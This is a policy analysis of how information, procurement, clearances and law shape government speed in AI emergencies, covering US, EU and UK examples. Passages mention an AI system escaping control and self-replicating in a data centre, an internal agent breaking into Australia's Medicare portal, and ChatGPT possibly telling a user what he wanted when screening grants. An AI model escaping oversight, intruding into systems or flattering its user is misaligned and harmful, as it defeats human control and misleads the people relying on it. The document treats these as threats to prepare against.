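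AI crises also differ from floods because an opponent can read the rules. A hostile state might set off a trigger to make a country shut down its own services, and an attacker who knew that the threshold was 20 hospitals could stop at 19. An AI company might avoid running a test if the result could get it into trouble. Keeping the exact thresholds secret would make them harder to exploit, but would also make it harder for parliament and the public to check whether the government had followed its own rules.

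Before relying on a trigger, a government could run it for a year without acting on it and count how often it goes off. This would show how many false alarms to expect, but not how many emergencies the trigger would miss. Britain has already done some of the preparation. UK Government (2026), its official response to the Inquiry, describes draft plans for each catastrophic risk that set out which committees will meet and how they should make decisions. These plans save officials from working out who is in charge, and a trigger would go further by making some of the decisions in advance.

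### How information can create political will

People become willing to act partly because of what they learn, so better information could also help where the main obstacle is political, though whether it does depends on more than its accuracy.

A warning has to be credible. Almost half of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought that the prediction market would have been used more if officials had known its record. One believed that a few stories of forecasts changing a senior official's decision would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study. An AI system with two years of good forecasts on ordinary questions would have both the record and the stories. Its record would also give a minister some protection by making it easier to justify acting on the system's warnings.

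Warnings are also more likely to prompt action when everyone knows that everyone else has seen them. By July 2011, specialists had been warning about Somalia for almost a year. That month the UN publicly summed up their conclusion in one formally defined word, famine, and each donor then knew that journalists and other donors had heard it too. Funding doubled within a month. The declaration was probably not the only reason, since conditions in Somalia were also getting worse, but it made the crisis much more embarrassing to ignore. A government could get a weaker version of this effect by sending the same dated assessment to several ministers at once, so that none of them could later claim not to have known.

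Finally, leaders need a specific proposal to agree to. A minister who is told that a cyberattack on hospitals is likely still has to work out what to do, but one who is asked to approve disconnecting 12 named hospitals at midnight, at a cost of £20 million and with staff ready, only has to say yes or no. In early 2020, British ministers had no detailed plan for a lockdown, which must have made it harder to choose one. When the Delta variant arrived, they had a much better option, because each week of delay allowed more people to be vaccinated. AI tools could be quite useful here because they can draft and compare options much faster than officials can, though departments would still have to confirm that the options were practical.

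Expert advice and a specific option do not guarantee that a government will act. In the autumn of 2020, the UK's leading scientists advised Boris Johnson to impose a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown, and he rejected it.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Past crises are hard to use as evidence because investigators mostly study failures, and warnings look clearer once everyone knows what happened. But the two explanations make different predictions. If lack of information is the main cause of delay, governments should act sooner as warnings improve, and officials should act soon after they see a good one. If lack of political will is the main cause, better warnings should do little to shorten the delay. It should shrink when leaders have less to lose by acting, or when the public starts to blame them for waiting.

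Governments could test this by recording five times in every emergency:

1. when the evidence first existed;
2. when a decision-maker first saw it;
3. when somebody proposed a specific action;
4. when the decision-maker approved or rejected it;
5. when the action began.

A long delay before ministers learned of a problem would point to poor detection or communication, and AI tools might shorten it. A long delay between their learning of it and receiving a specific proposal would suggest that nobody had planned, and AI could help with that too. If most of the delay came between the proposal and a decision, the likely causes would be a lack of will or an honest disagreement about the best policy. To help tell these apart, ministers could write down why they were waiting and what would change their minds. A minister who really disagreed should be able to name some evidence that would settle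 the matter.

An experiment would be more convincing. In a crisis exercise, organisers could divide teams of officials at random into four groups, giving AI analysis to some, a pre-agreed trigger to others, both to a third group and neither to the rest. If the invented 100-hour response were realistic, the average times would look like this:

| | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 100 hours | 60 hours |
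| AI analysis | 73 hours | 33 hours |

The most informative result would be how long teams with AI analysis but no trigger took. If they finished in about 73 hours, better information would have led to faster action without any change in the politics. If they still took 100 hours because they spent the saved time waiting for one another to commit, lack of political will would be the binding constraint. The tools might still be worth buying then, but only together with triggers.

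People in an exercise do not risk their careers, so they would probably hesitate less than real ministers. Organisers could make the exercise more realistic by telling teams at the start that they will later have to defend their decisions to legislators and journalists, including any expensive action against an attack that never comes.

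## How procurement, security approval and clearances delay government use of AI

A government that wants an AI tool can't use it the day a company releases it. Officials first have to find the money, buy the tool, check its security, connect it to their data and train staff. For secret work, the people who install and use it also need vetting. The United States is a good example because it publishes figures for several of these steps.

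### From a company's release to an analyst's desk

Suppose an analyst at a US agency wants a new model to compare reports of cyberattacks, some of them classified, and draft a daily summary.

An agency must first write a requirement setting out what the tool has to do, which helps stop it from buying things it has no use for. It also needs money, and it started planning this year's budget long before the model it wants existed. The central Technology Modernization Fund can help, and has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies. However, Brookings reports that applicants must write detailed plans covering several years and usually have to repay the money.

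Contracting officers buy AI tools under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, whose competition rules make it harder for officials to overpay or favour their friends. An order under an existing contract may take days, while a new competition can take many months, especially if a losing bidder challenges the result.

Most frontier models run on a company's computers, so using one means sending government data there. The FedRAMP programme reviews the security of such cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to start its own review from scratch. It began in 2011, and Congress put it into law in late 2022, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). Without such a review, a break-in at one careless supplier could expose the data of dozens of agencies.

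A tool with FedRAMP approval still needs an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official formally accepts the security risk of running it on the agency's network with the agency's data. The official's staff check which files the tool can reach, who can log in and what else it connects to. If something goes wrong later, the authorisation shows who accepted the risk. The weakness, as Brookings notes, is that the assessment describes the system at one moment, and a major change usually triggers a new assessment. That is reasonable for software that changes once a year, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so an agency may keep an old model to avoid one.

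The analyst's secret reports are on a network that is separate from the internet, so the company must install a copy of the model there. The separation makes the reports harder to steal and keeps the company from seeing what the analyst asks. The engineers who install and repair the model need security clearances and an approved room to work in. The government vets them to find anyone whom a foreign state could bribe or blackmail, or has already recruited.

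The agency also has to prepare its data. In *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Roisman and colleagues, 2025), officials, companies and researchers stressed that agencies need well-organised data and the staff to prepare it before AI can do much for them. Privacy law may limit which records the agency can use. If the agency wants to survey the public about a tool, approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act can take six to nine months. The Act is meant to protect people from pointless government forms, so a tool that only officials use should mostly avoid it.

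Finally, the analyst needs training, above all in where the tool tends to fail.

### How long a clearance takes

The wait for a clearance is often the longest of these waits. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, divides the process into three stages in its latest figures for employees of defence contractors.

| Stage | New Secret clearance | New Top Secret clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | 21 days | 20 days |
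| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Deciding the case | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

More than half of the wait for a security clearance comes after investigators have finished, so faster investigations, which have received most of the publicity, can cut it by less than half.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows much faster investigations, averaging 60 days, down from 157, for the group that includes Top Secret cases. This average leaves out the slowest 10 per cent of cases. If the 60-day and 97-day averages described the same people, the slowest tenth would have waited about 430 days, since 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 430 = 97. This is only a rough estimate because the two groups are not identical. The slowest cases matter for AI because an agency may need one particular specialist,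 and many AI researchers have foreign relatives or have worked abroad, which probably makes their cases slower.

The official data on clearance times are unreliable. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* found that one government report put the average time for a Secret clearance at 104 days, while the next put it at 92 days for the same quarter, with no explanation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that figures were inaccurate and incomplete, and that nobody measures some of the time at the start of the process. A separate GAO audit found that agencies had missed their targets for nearly every stage, and that new Top Secret clearances took increasingly long between 2022 and 2025. Times have improved since, but the queue of pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer.

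One shortcut is to let people start work after a preliminary check, which about 80 per cent of those going through vetting can do, according to the Performance Accountability Council. That figure comes from the roughly half of agencies that replied and covers many jobs that involve no secrets, so it is weak evidence about engineers who have to work on a secret network. A more useful shortcut is to find someone who already has a clearance. Moving such a person to another part of the Defense Department takes up to two days.

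### Which delays hold up the rest

Adding up the time each step takes overstates the total delay, because some steps can happen at the same time. A company can apply to FedRAMP before any agency wants its product, and an agency can organise its data while contracting officers are still negotiating. But authorisation mostly has to wait until there is a system to assess, and a contractor's employee usually can't start being vetted until a contract requires it.

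Suppose an agency takes 30 days to define its requirement, 90 to buy an AI tool, 60 to prepare the data, 60 to authorise the tool and 14 to train staff. These five figures are invented. FedRAMP's review takes another 35 days and a new Top Secret clearance 243, both close to the measured averages. If the steps ran one after another, they would take 532 days.

If the FedRAMP review and the data work start on the first day, alongside the requirement, the tool is ready on an ordinary network after 30 + 90 + 60 + 14 = 194 days. On a secret network, the same schedule takes 437 days if the engineer needs a new clearance and authorisation has to wait for the installation, or 196 days if the engineer already has a clearance and needs only the two-day transfer.

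In this example, abolishing FedRAMP would save no time, because its review finishes long before the purchase does. If the review took a year, as it did on average in 2024, the tool would reach the ordinary network after 439 days instead of 194. The step that holds up deployment may differ from tool to tool.

### Who had Claude Mythos, and who did not

The clearest recent case of agencies waiting for a model had little to do with procurement, security approval or clearances. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 selected companies and other organisations, but decided against a public release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The obvious use for government agencies was to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

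| US government body | Access to Mythos Preview in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Using it by 21 April |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Reportedly testing it in April |
| Treasury | Negotiating for access in April |
| CISA, the cybersecurity agency | None in April; full access in June |
| Other civilian agencies | Several still without access or guidance in June |

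The April entries come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and the June entries from two Defense One reports, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) and *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

Anthropic was rationing its Mythos model, but the White House was also holding agencies back. In April, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, emailed Cabinet departments to say that officials were preparing safeguards that would let the departments use Mythos. The email neither promised access nor gave a date, according to Bloomberg's report in the Miami Herald. Days later, a spokesperson for Barbaccia's office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), said it was not giving agencies access to anything, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026). President Trump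 had also ordered agencies to remove Anthropic's products within six months, after a dispute over the terms on which the military could use them.

By June, several agencies' chief information officers were complaining about the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House. One of Defense One's sources described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic, while others had heard nothing. Anthropic briefed agencies itself on 7 and 8 May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). The cyber director's office did not comment, and one source said the office had argued for wider access in some cases.

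CISA's lack of access to the model was the most surprising, because banks and power companies look to it for advice on this sort of threat. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether that was why it lacked access. CISA got the model about two months after the first organisations did, but still had no instructions from the White House on how to use it. By then, Anthropic already had a successor, Mythos 5.

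This account relies mostly on anonymous officials, some of whom were annoyed, but none of them blamed FedRAMP, authorisation or clearances. The National Security Agency was using Mythos even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so a determined agency could evidently get it. Other agencies were delayed mainly by a political decision, or the lack of one, and faster paperwork would not have helped.

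The harm caused by the delay is harder to judge. One source told Defense One that agencies with access would still have had to check each flaw the model reported and decide what to do about it. Some agencies without access worked with companies to repair known flaws faster, which they could start immediately.

### What the reforms have achieved

Successive administrations have tried to speed up the ordinary process. In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it. The White House (2025) promised that they would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". The memoranda kept much of what the Biden administration had set up, including a chief AI officer in each agency and public lists of AI uses.

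Agencies reported far more uses of AI that year, but the number was already rising fast, so the memoranda can't be credited with much of the increase. The growth was also uneven. Brookings found an average of 211 uses per large agency, 48 per medium-sized agency and 5 per small agency. Small agencies have to complete many of the same forms as large ones with far fewer staff.

FedRAMP authorisations used to take more than a year on average and now take about five weeks, according to the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme and buys many goods and services for other agencies. By July 2025, GSA (2025) had counted 114 authorisations in the fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total. It credits a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks.

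The redesign can't explain most of that increase, because only four of the new authorisations had come through it by then. A more likely cause is that managers moved nearly all the staff onto the backlog of traditional applications, as FedRAMP (2025) describes. The five weeks is the typical time for reviewing applications in FedRAMP's queue, according to a July 2025 update (FedRAMP, 2025). It excludes the months a company spends preparing its application and the time each agency takes to grant its own authorisation to operate.

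FedRAMP 20x could matter more in future because it lets a company apply without first finding an agency to sponsor it, which should help new AI firms that have no government customers. According to FedTech (2026), it also matches the checks to the task, so a public website need not meet the standards for highly sensitive data, and it gives AI services priority. The first pilot drew 26 applications and had produced 12 authorisations by September 2025, all at the lowest security level, which is too low for an analyst working with sensitive data. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes the applications as ranging from excellent to "terribly confusing". A government shutdown then delayed the next phase, which FedRAMP completed in March 2026.

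Central purchasing has probably helped small agencies most. Through the OneGov program, the General Services Administration negotiates prices for all agencies, so that each one does not have to bargain with the same company. USAi, a shared platform, lets staff try out AI models without their agency having to set up its own. Both save work, but they also increase the risk that agencies will make the same errors.

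OMB has also tried to give chief information officers the final say over their agencies' technology purchases (Federal News Network, 2026). On 31 March 2026 it followed this with a memorandum tightening oversight of technology spending (Crowell & Moring, *OMB Issues New Policy On Federal IT Transparency And Acquisition Oversight*, 2026). Within about ten weeks, some of the same officers were complaining that the White House would not let them decide about Mythos, which suggests that their authority over purchases is limited when a more senior office can veto the product.

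The Defense Department has quicker ways to acquire AI, including "other transaction" agreements, which can pay for prototypes and are exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its secret networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Civilian agencies have no arrangements on that scale.

A month later, President Trump gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) aims to close the gap between the AI tools available to the public and those available to national security staff. It also ordered common testing methods and shared exchanges for data and models. If agencies accepted one another's test results,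 a tool would need a full assessment only once, which might save more time than any change to purchasing. The deadline for rewriting procedures passed on 3 October, but progress would be better measured by how soon analysts get the models.

Agencies also need people who can judge what they are buying. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that a programme called Tech Force had brought in about 500 engineers by November 2026. They serve for two years, so an engineer who had to wait eight months for a Top Secret clearance would be a third of the way through the term before starting classified work.

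### Buying in an emergency

Governments can buy much faster in an emergency. US law lets an agency limit competition when its need is so urgent that waiting would seriously harm the government. The agency should still approach as many suppliers as is practical, and the contract normally can't last longer than a year. Agencies defending against or recovering from a cyberattack can also use simplified procedures for larger purchases than usual.

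These powers shorten one step. In the earlier example, suppose they reduce the purchase from 90 days to 5.

| Where the tool will run | Normal purchase | Emergency purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 194 days | 109 days |
| Secret network, engineer already cleared | 196 days | 111 days |
| Secret network, engineer needs a new clearance | 437 days | 352 days |

Even 109 days is much too long to wait during a cyber campaign that unfolds over a week. The emergency purchase does not change the security assessment, vetting, data or training, and it provides no money.

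Officials can hurry some of the other steps at their own discretion. They can sign a temporary authorisation, for example, or grant someone an interim clearance. What they can't do is get the protection of a full check without doing the check. Suppose each day without the tool costs $1 million, a full security assessment takes 60 days, and a serious compromise would cost $2 billion. If the assessment would catch any such problem, skipping it makes sense only when the chance of a problem is below 60/2,000, or 3 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

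In an AI crisis, delay might cost far more than $1 million a day, which favours skipping the assessment. But skipping it would also be riskier than usual, because attackers know that frightened officials install software quickly, and the AI system causing the crisis might be related to the one being offered. A sensible compromise is to start with a tool that can read a copy of the data but can't change anything, and to give it more access as the checks proceed.

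Buying in a hurry is risky even when the product is simple. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government bought protective equipment, often without competition, and ended up with large amounts of unusable stock and accusations of favouritism. Rushed purchases of AI could be riskier, because a model is much harder to inspect than protective equipment.

### Standby teams and tools prepared outside government

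Much of the delay comes before anyone can use a tool, so some people want to do the preparatory work early and outside government. Vaintrob suggests that AI experts form standby teams ready to join agencies at short notice. These teams could prepare training courses, instructions for installing AI quickly but safely, and monitoring tools tailored to particular agencies. They could also keep testing the leading models, so that officials buying in a hurry would have test results to consult.

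Vaintrob mentions the Intergovernmental Personnel Act as a way to bring in such people. The act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some non-profit organisations. It does not cover ordinary companies, so an agency could not use it to borrow an engineer from an AI developer, where much of the expertise is.

In a June memorandum, President Trump told officials to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the concept "novel and untested" and lists the time needed for security clearances among its practical problems.

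A more basic objection, from one reader of Vaintrob's paper, is that anything prepared outside government would still need several levels of approval, a purchase and staff training during the crisis. This might take as long as it would for the government to make its own tools and plans.

The objection is right about a tool that nobody in government has seen before the crisis. Having good software ready on a university's server would save only the time needed to write it, which was not among the delays in the example. But an agency can also complete much of the approval before a crisis. Suppose it has already signed a contract that it can activate when needed, authorised the tool and connected it to its data. If it then needs 2 days to transfer in a cleared engineer and 14 to train staff, the tool is ready in 16 days. If the staff have already practised with the tool in exercises, it is ready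 in 2 days.

This kind of readiness takes continuing work. The agency would have to reassess the tool whenever the company replaced the model, and keep clearances active for experts it might never call. It would also have to decide what to do about experts whose employer was responsible for the emergency. They might understand the system better than anyone, but would also have the strongest reasons to play down what it had done. The agency could ask them for technical explanations and leave the recommendations to others.

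A standby team could also avoid much of the delay by doing work that isn't secret. During a cyberattack on hospitals, it could study samples of the malware, test repairs on its own computers and advise officials by telephone. None of that requires a clearance or a connection to a government network. The government would only need to know whom to call and to have agreed beforehand on how to share the samples.

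None of this would be fast enough for a crisis that unfolds in hours, where even a two-day transfer is too long.

### Britain's different route

The National Security Agency's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The American Bazaar. AISI tests new models for the government and already works with the companies that make them, so Anthropic had a government body to deal with. The US had a similar body in the Commerce Department, which was also reportedly testing the model in April. In both countries, ordinary departments do not get access to a model just because a testing body has it.

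Each British department judges cloud services for itself, using principles published by the national cyber agency. Britain has no close equivalent of FedRAMP. Departments can often buy from lists of suppliers that have already agreed terms. These arrangements probably make it easier for one keen department to start early, but the next may have to repeat much of the work. British law also allows purchases without competition in cases of extreme urgency, but, as in the US, this does not speed up vetting or security checks.

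A government can introduce AI quickly when most of the approvals are already in place. The British trial of Microsoft's Copilot reached 20,000 staff within a few months, largely because Copilot came inside office software that departments had bought and secured years before. A better tool from an unfamiliar company would have had to go through most of the approval process, so the quickest route to AI tends to favour suppliers that a government already relies on.

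## What the law requires when officials use AI in emergency decisions

Officials who have a working AI tool still need legal authority to act on its results. Suppose an agency uses an AI system to look for other AI systems that have escaped their developers' control. At 8 p.m. the tool estimates a 60 per cent chance that one is running in a commercial data centre and copying itself to other computers. The agency wants the centre shut down by midnight. The owner replies that the centre's unusual traffic comes from a customer training a large model.

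The agency's lawyers would ask who has the power to order a shutdown, which official must make the decision, what reasons and records the agency needs, and how the owner could challenge the order. They would ask much the same questions about a human inspector's warning. American, European and British laws mostly treat an AI assessment as one more piece of evidence, and the official who acts on it is responsible for the result.

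### Finding the power in American law

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, and Congress wrote the main emergency statutes without runaway AI in mind. The National Emergencies Act lets the president declare an emergency, but the declaration only allows the use of powers found in other laws. None of the laws that officials would likely use fits the data centre case well.

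| Route | What it allows | Problem in this case |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president can prohibit the use of property in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come mainly from abroad |
| Communications Act | The president can close radio stations in an emergency, and wire communication facilities in a war or threat of war | A data centre may be neither |
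| Defense Production Act | The president can make companies put government orders first | Congress designed it to get things made, not switched off |
| Emergency directive from CISA, the cybersecurity agency | Civilian agencies must protect or disconnect their own systems | It does not bind a private owner |
| Warrant or court order | A judge can authorise a search, a seizure or a shutdown | The agency must usually show that somebody has broken the law |

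IEEPA is the broadest of these. President Trump had used it to impose tariffs, but the US Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026 that the act does not allow this, because the nine kinds of action Congress listed, such as blocking and prohibiting, do not include taxing.

Prohibiting the use of a data centre is much closer to that list than a tariff, so the ruling would not by itself prevent a shutdown. The agency would have more trouble showing a link to a foreign country. IEEPA might cover chips that a Chinese company had rented, but probably not an American company's model running in an American company's building.

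Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges expect clear wording before they accept that Congress has delegated a power of great economic and political importance. They saw no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the act was enough, so this reasoning lacks a majority. But a president who used a vague clause to close every large data centre in the country would probably face the same objection.

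Without a statute, the president would have to rely on the Constitution alone. President Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the steel mills during the Korean War because he feared that a strike would leave troops short of weapons, but the Supreme Court rejected the seizure. State governors may have stronger legal authority. California's governor, for example, can commandeer private property in a state of emergency.

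The quickest lawful way for officials to act may be to get a warrant, which federal judges can issue by telephone. In April 2021, the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' code from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners. That case involved an obvious crime, but it is less clear who has committed a crime if an AI system is copying itself without anyone's instructions.

### Reasons, records and American courts

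Federal agencies must also follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires fairly little before an agency issues an order to one company. But before making a general rule, such as one requiring all large data centres to install a remote cut-off switch, the agency would normally have to publish a draft and consider comments, which takes months.

The act's good-cause exception lets an agency skip those steps when they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", as long as it explains why. An AI warning could help show good cause. But courts read the exception narrowly and are unsympathetic when an agency's own delay created the urgency.

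The Constitution usually entitles owners to a hearing before the government takes away the use of their property, but in an emergency the hearing can come later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt a coal mine at once if they found an immediate danger. Officials had to answer a mine owner's request for temporary relief within five days, and the shutdown order expired after 30 days unless they had held a hearing. Congress could write a very similar law for data centres.

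If the owner sues, a judge will ask whether the order was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge can uphold the order without agreeing with it, but the agency has to show that it considered the relevant evidence and that the evidence is rationally connected to the decision. It must show this from the administrative record, which is the material its officials had before them at the time. Its lawyers must defend the order with the reasons the agency gave when it issued the order, not with reasons they thought of afterwards.

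A record that contained only the figure "60 per cent" would be very thin. A much stronger one would include:

- the traffic data, the version of the AI tool and the exact question staff put to it;
- how often the tool's earlier warnings had proved right;
- the owner's explanation, and why the official did not believe it;
- why a smaller step, such as cutting the building's outside connections, would not have been enough.

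The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the 1946 act, so nobody can challenge a presidential order as arbitrary and capricious. The owner could still argue that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond the statute. The owner could also sue the officials who carried it out, although judges disagree about how closely they can examine an agency that is only following the president's instructions.

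Courts may also be reluctant to decide whether an emergency exists. In the tariff case, the government argued that judges could not review the president's declarations. The court did not need to settle this, because it found that IEEPA would not authorise tariffs even in a real emergency. An owner might therefore find it harder to win by arguing that the AI system was under control than by arguing that the statute did not cover data centres.

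### Europe's rules for the tool and for the order

In Europe, the power to close a building quickly comes mostly from national law, such as the general power of the German police to avert danger. EU law has more to do with the AI systems involved, both the agency's tool and the system that may have escaped.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to give the EU's AI Office stronger powers over companies' systems. For most systems that a company builds on its own general model, the office can inspect premises, order the company to keep data, and restrict or recall the system. A recall can include disabling it. The company can see much of the evidence against it and go to the EU's Court of Justice. Under EU product law, it normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. If safety requires urgent action, officials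 can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

However, the office may have no power over an unreleased model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, includes an exclusion for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion might cover a model that escaped from a developer's internal test, and the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one.

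The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, which include some in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The organisation using the system must keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. The act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

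It is unclear whether these duties cover the agency's tool. Software that helps to run a data centre safely probably counts as high-risk, but a tool that monitors the centre from outside and assesses someone else's AI is not clearly on the high-risk list. The duties have also been delayed.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The emergency exception |
| 2 December 2027 | Human oversight, logs and other duties for the listed high-risk uses |
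| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

*Article 46*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains an emergency exception, or derogation, that lets a national regulator allow the use of a high-risk system before it has passed the usual checks. The regulator can do this for exceptional reasons, such as protecting lives or key infrastructure. If waiting for permission would take too long, police and civil protection authorities can start using the system and ask for permission during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

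The exception is already in force, but it will have little effect until the duties it relaxes apply in December 2027. It also relaxes the rules less than it seems to, because the regulator can give permission only after concluding that the system meets the act's standards. If the regulator refused permission on Thursday, officials could delete the assessment, but they could not undo the data centre's shutdown, which would have begun on Tuesday.

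The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore use the tool without following the act's rules on oversight or logs. The act would cover a tool that the police also used for ordinary crime. The exclusion does not give anyone the power to close a data centre, and national courts could still review an order to do so.

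European data protection law limits decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Governments can authorise such decisions by law, with safeguards. The rule protects people, so it could help a customer whose account the agency's software had suspended automatically, but not the company that owns the data centre. The rule may still apply when an official gives the final approval. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

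### Britain's emergency regulations

British ministers could give themselves the power to close the data centre by making emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act. The King normally makes these on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if arranging this would cause serious delay. The minister has to state in writing what the emergency is and why the legal conditions are met. One condition is that existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse seven days after they reach Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike down any of these regulations.

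A minister could in principle sign such regulations before midnight, but someone would have to draft them first, so it makes sense to have a draft ready. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed a more ordinary route, which would let ministers give directions to regulated companies, including large data centres, when national security was at risk.

British courts have long accepted that civil servants can take decisions in a minister's name. They have not clearly settled whether civil servants can leave these decisions to software, so the safest course is for a named person to consider the evidence and sign the decision. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, but judges often require them to do so as a matter of fairness.

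Fairness may also mean letting the owner reply before issuing an order. In 2009, the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank, Bank Mellat, because of fears about Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court ruled against the Treasury in 2013, partly because it had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand. The agency in the example has at least heard the owner's explanation. A ten-minute telephone call could significantly affect whether a court upholds the order.

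The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's rules on automated decisions. The old rule banned most important decisions made by a machine alone. The new one allows them in most cases if people can find out about the decision, comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to review it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health records. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so 500 account suspensions that an official approved in an hour would probably count.

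The Covid-19 pandemic showed that legal authority can lag behind events. The regulations that made the first lockdown compulsory in England came into force three days after Boris Johnson announced it. Ministers made the regulations under public health law, and Parliament did not vote on them until after they took effect. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later called for closer parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers, with time limits on the powers and regular reports on how ministers used them.

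### When officials relied on automated results

Three well-known failures show what can happen when officials act on automated results without proper checks. None was an emergency, and two involved nothing like a frontier model, but the same mistakes would be easy to repeat under the pressure of an emergency.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and assumed they had earned it evenly through the year. Suppose someone earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The scheme would assume they had earned A$650 every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, and would conclude they had hidden income. The person then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

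The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people in this way. Its lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful without a change in legislation. In 2017 a tribunal member repeatedly found that debts calculated like this had no legal basis, but the department neither appealed nor stopped, so the rulings affected only those individual cases. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

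The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit claims for risk, and one factor was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. Staff checked the highest-scoring claims by hand but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), were not told why a claim had scored highly. Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud or had to repay large sums over small errors. The country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rules until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

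Having a person in the process was not enough. A Dutch official who was given a high score without the reasons for it could do little except look for something wrong. The official on duty in the data centre case would be in the same position if the tool showed "60 per cent" without the traffic that figure was based on.

The American case is closer to current AI. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), the judgment in the resulting lawsuit, describes how this happened. Two staff members from DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting team, wanted to find grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One, Justin Fox, pasted short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI. He instructed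 it to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters.

Fox gave no definition of DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither staff member read the applications. ChatGPT flagged a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes and a project to recover damaged ancient Jewish texts. The judge suspected ChatGPT might have been giving the answers Fox seemed to want. Asking a monitoring tool whether there is any sign "at all" that a system could be out of control would risk the same problem.

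The law left decisions about the grants to the head of the National Endowment for the Humanities and its advisory council. The acting head, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He objected to some of the cancellations but told Fox in an email, "it's your decision". The DOGE staff overruled him and sent out the notices under his name. Fox had also warned him of "pressure from the top", a warning that Fox's colleague later admitted was only a tactic to speed things up.

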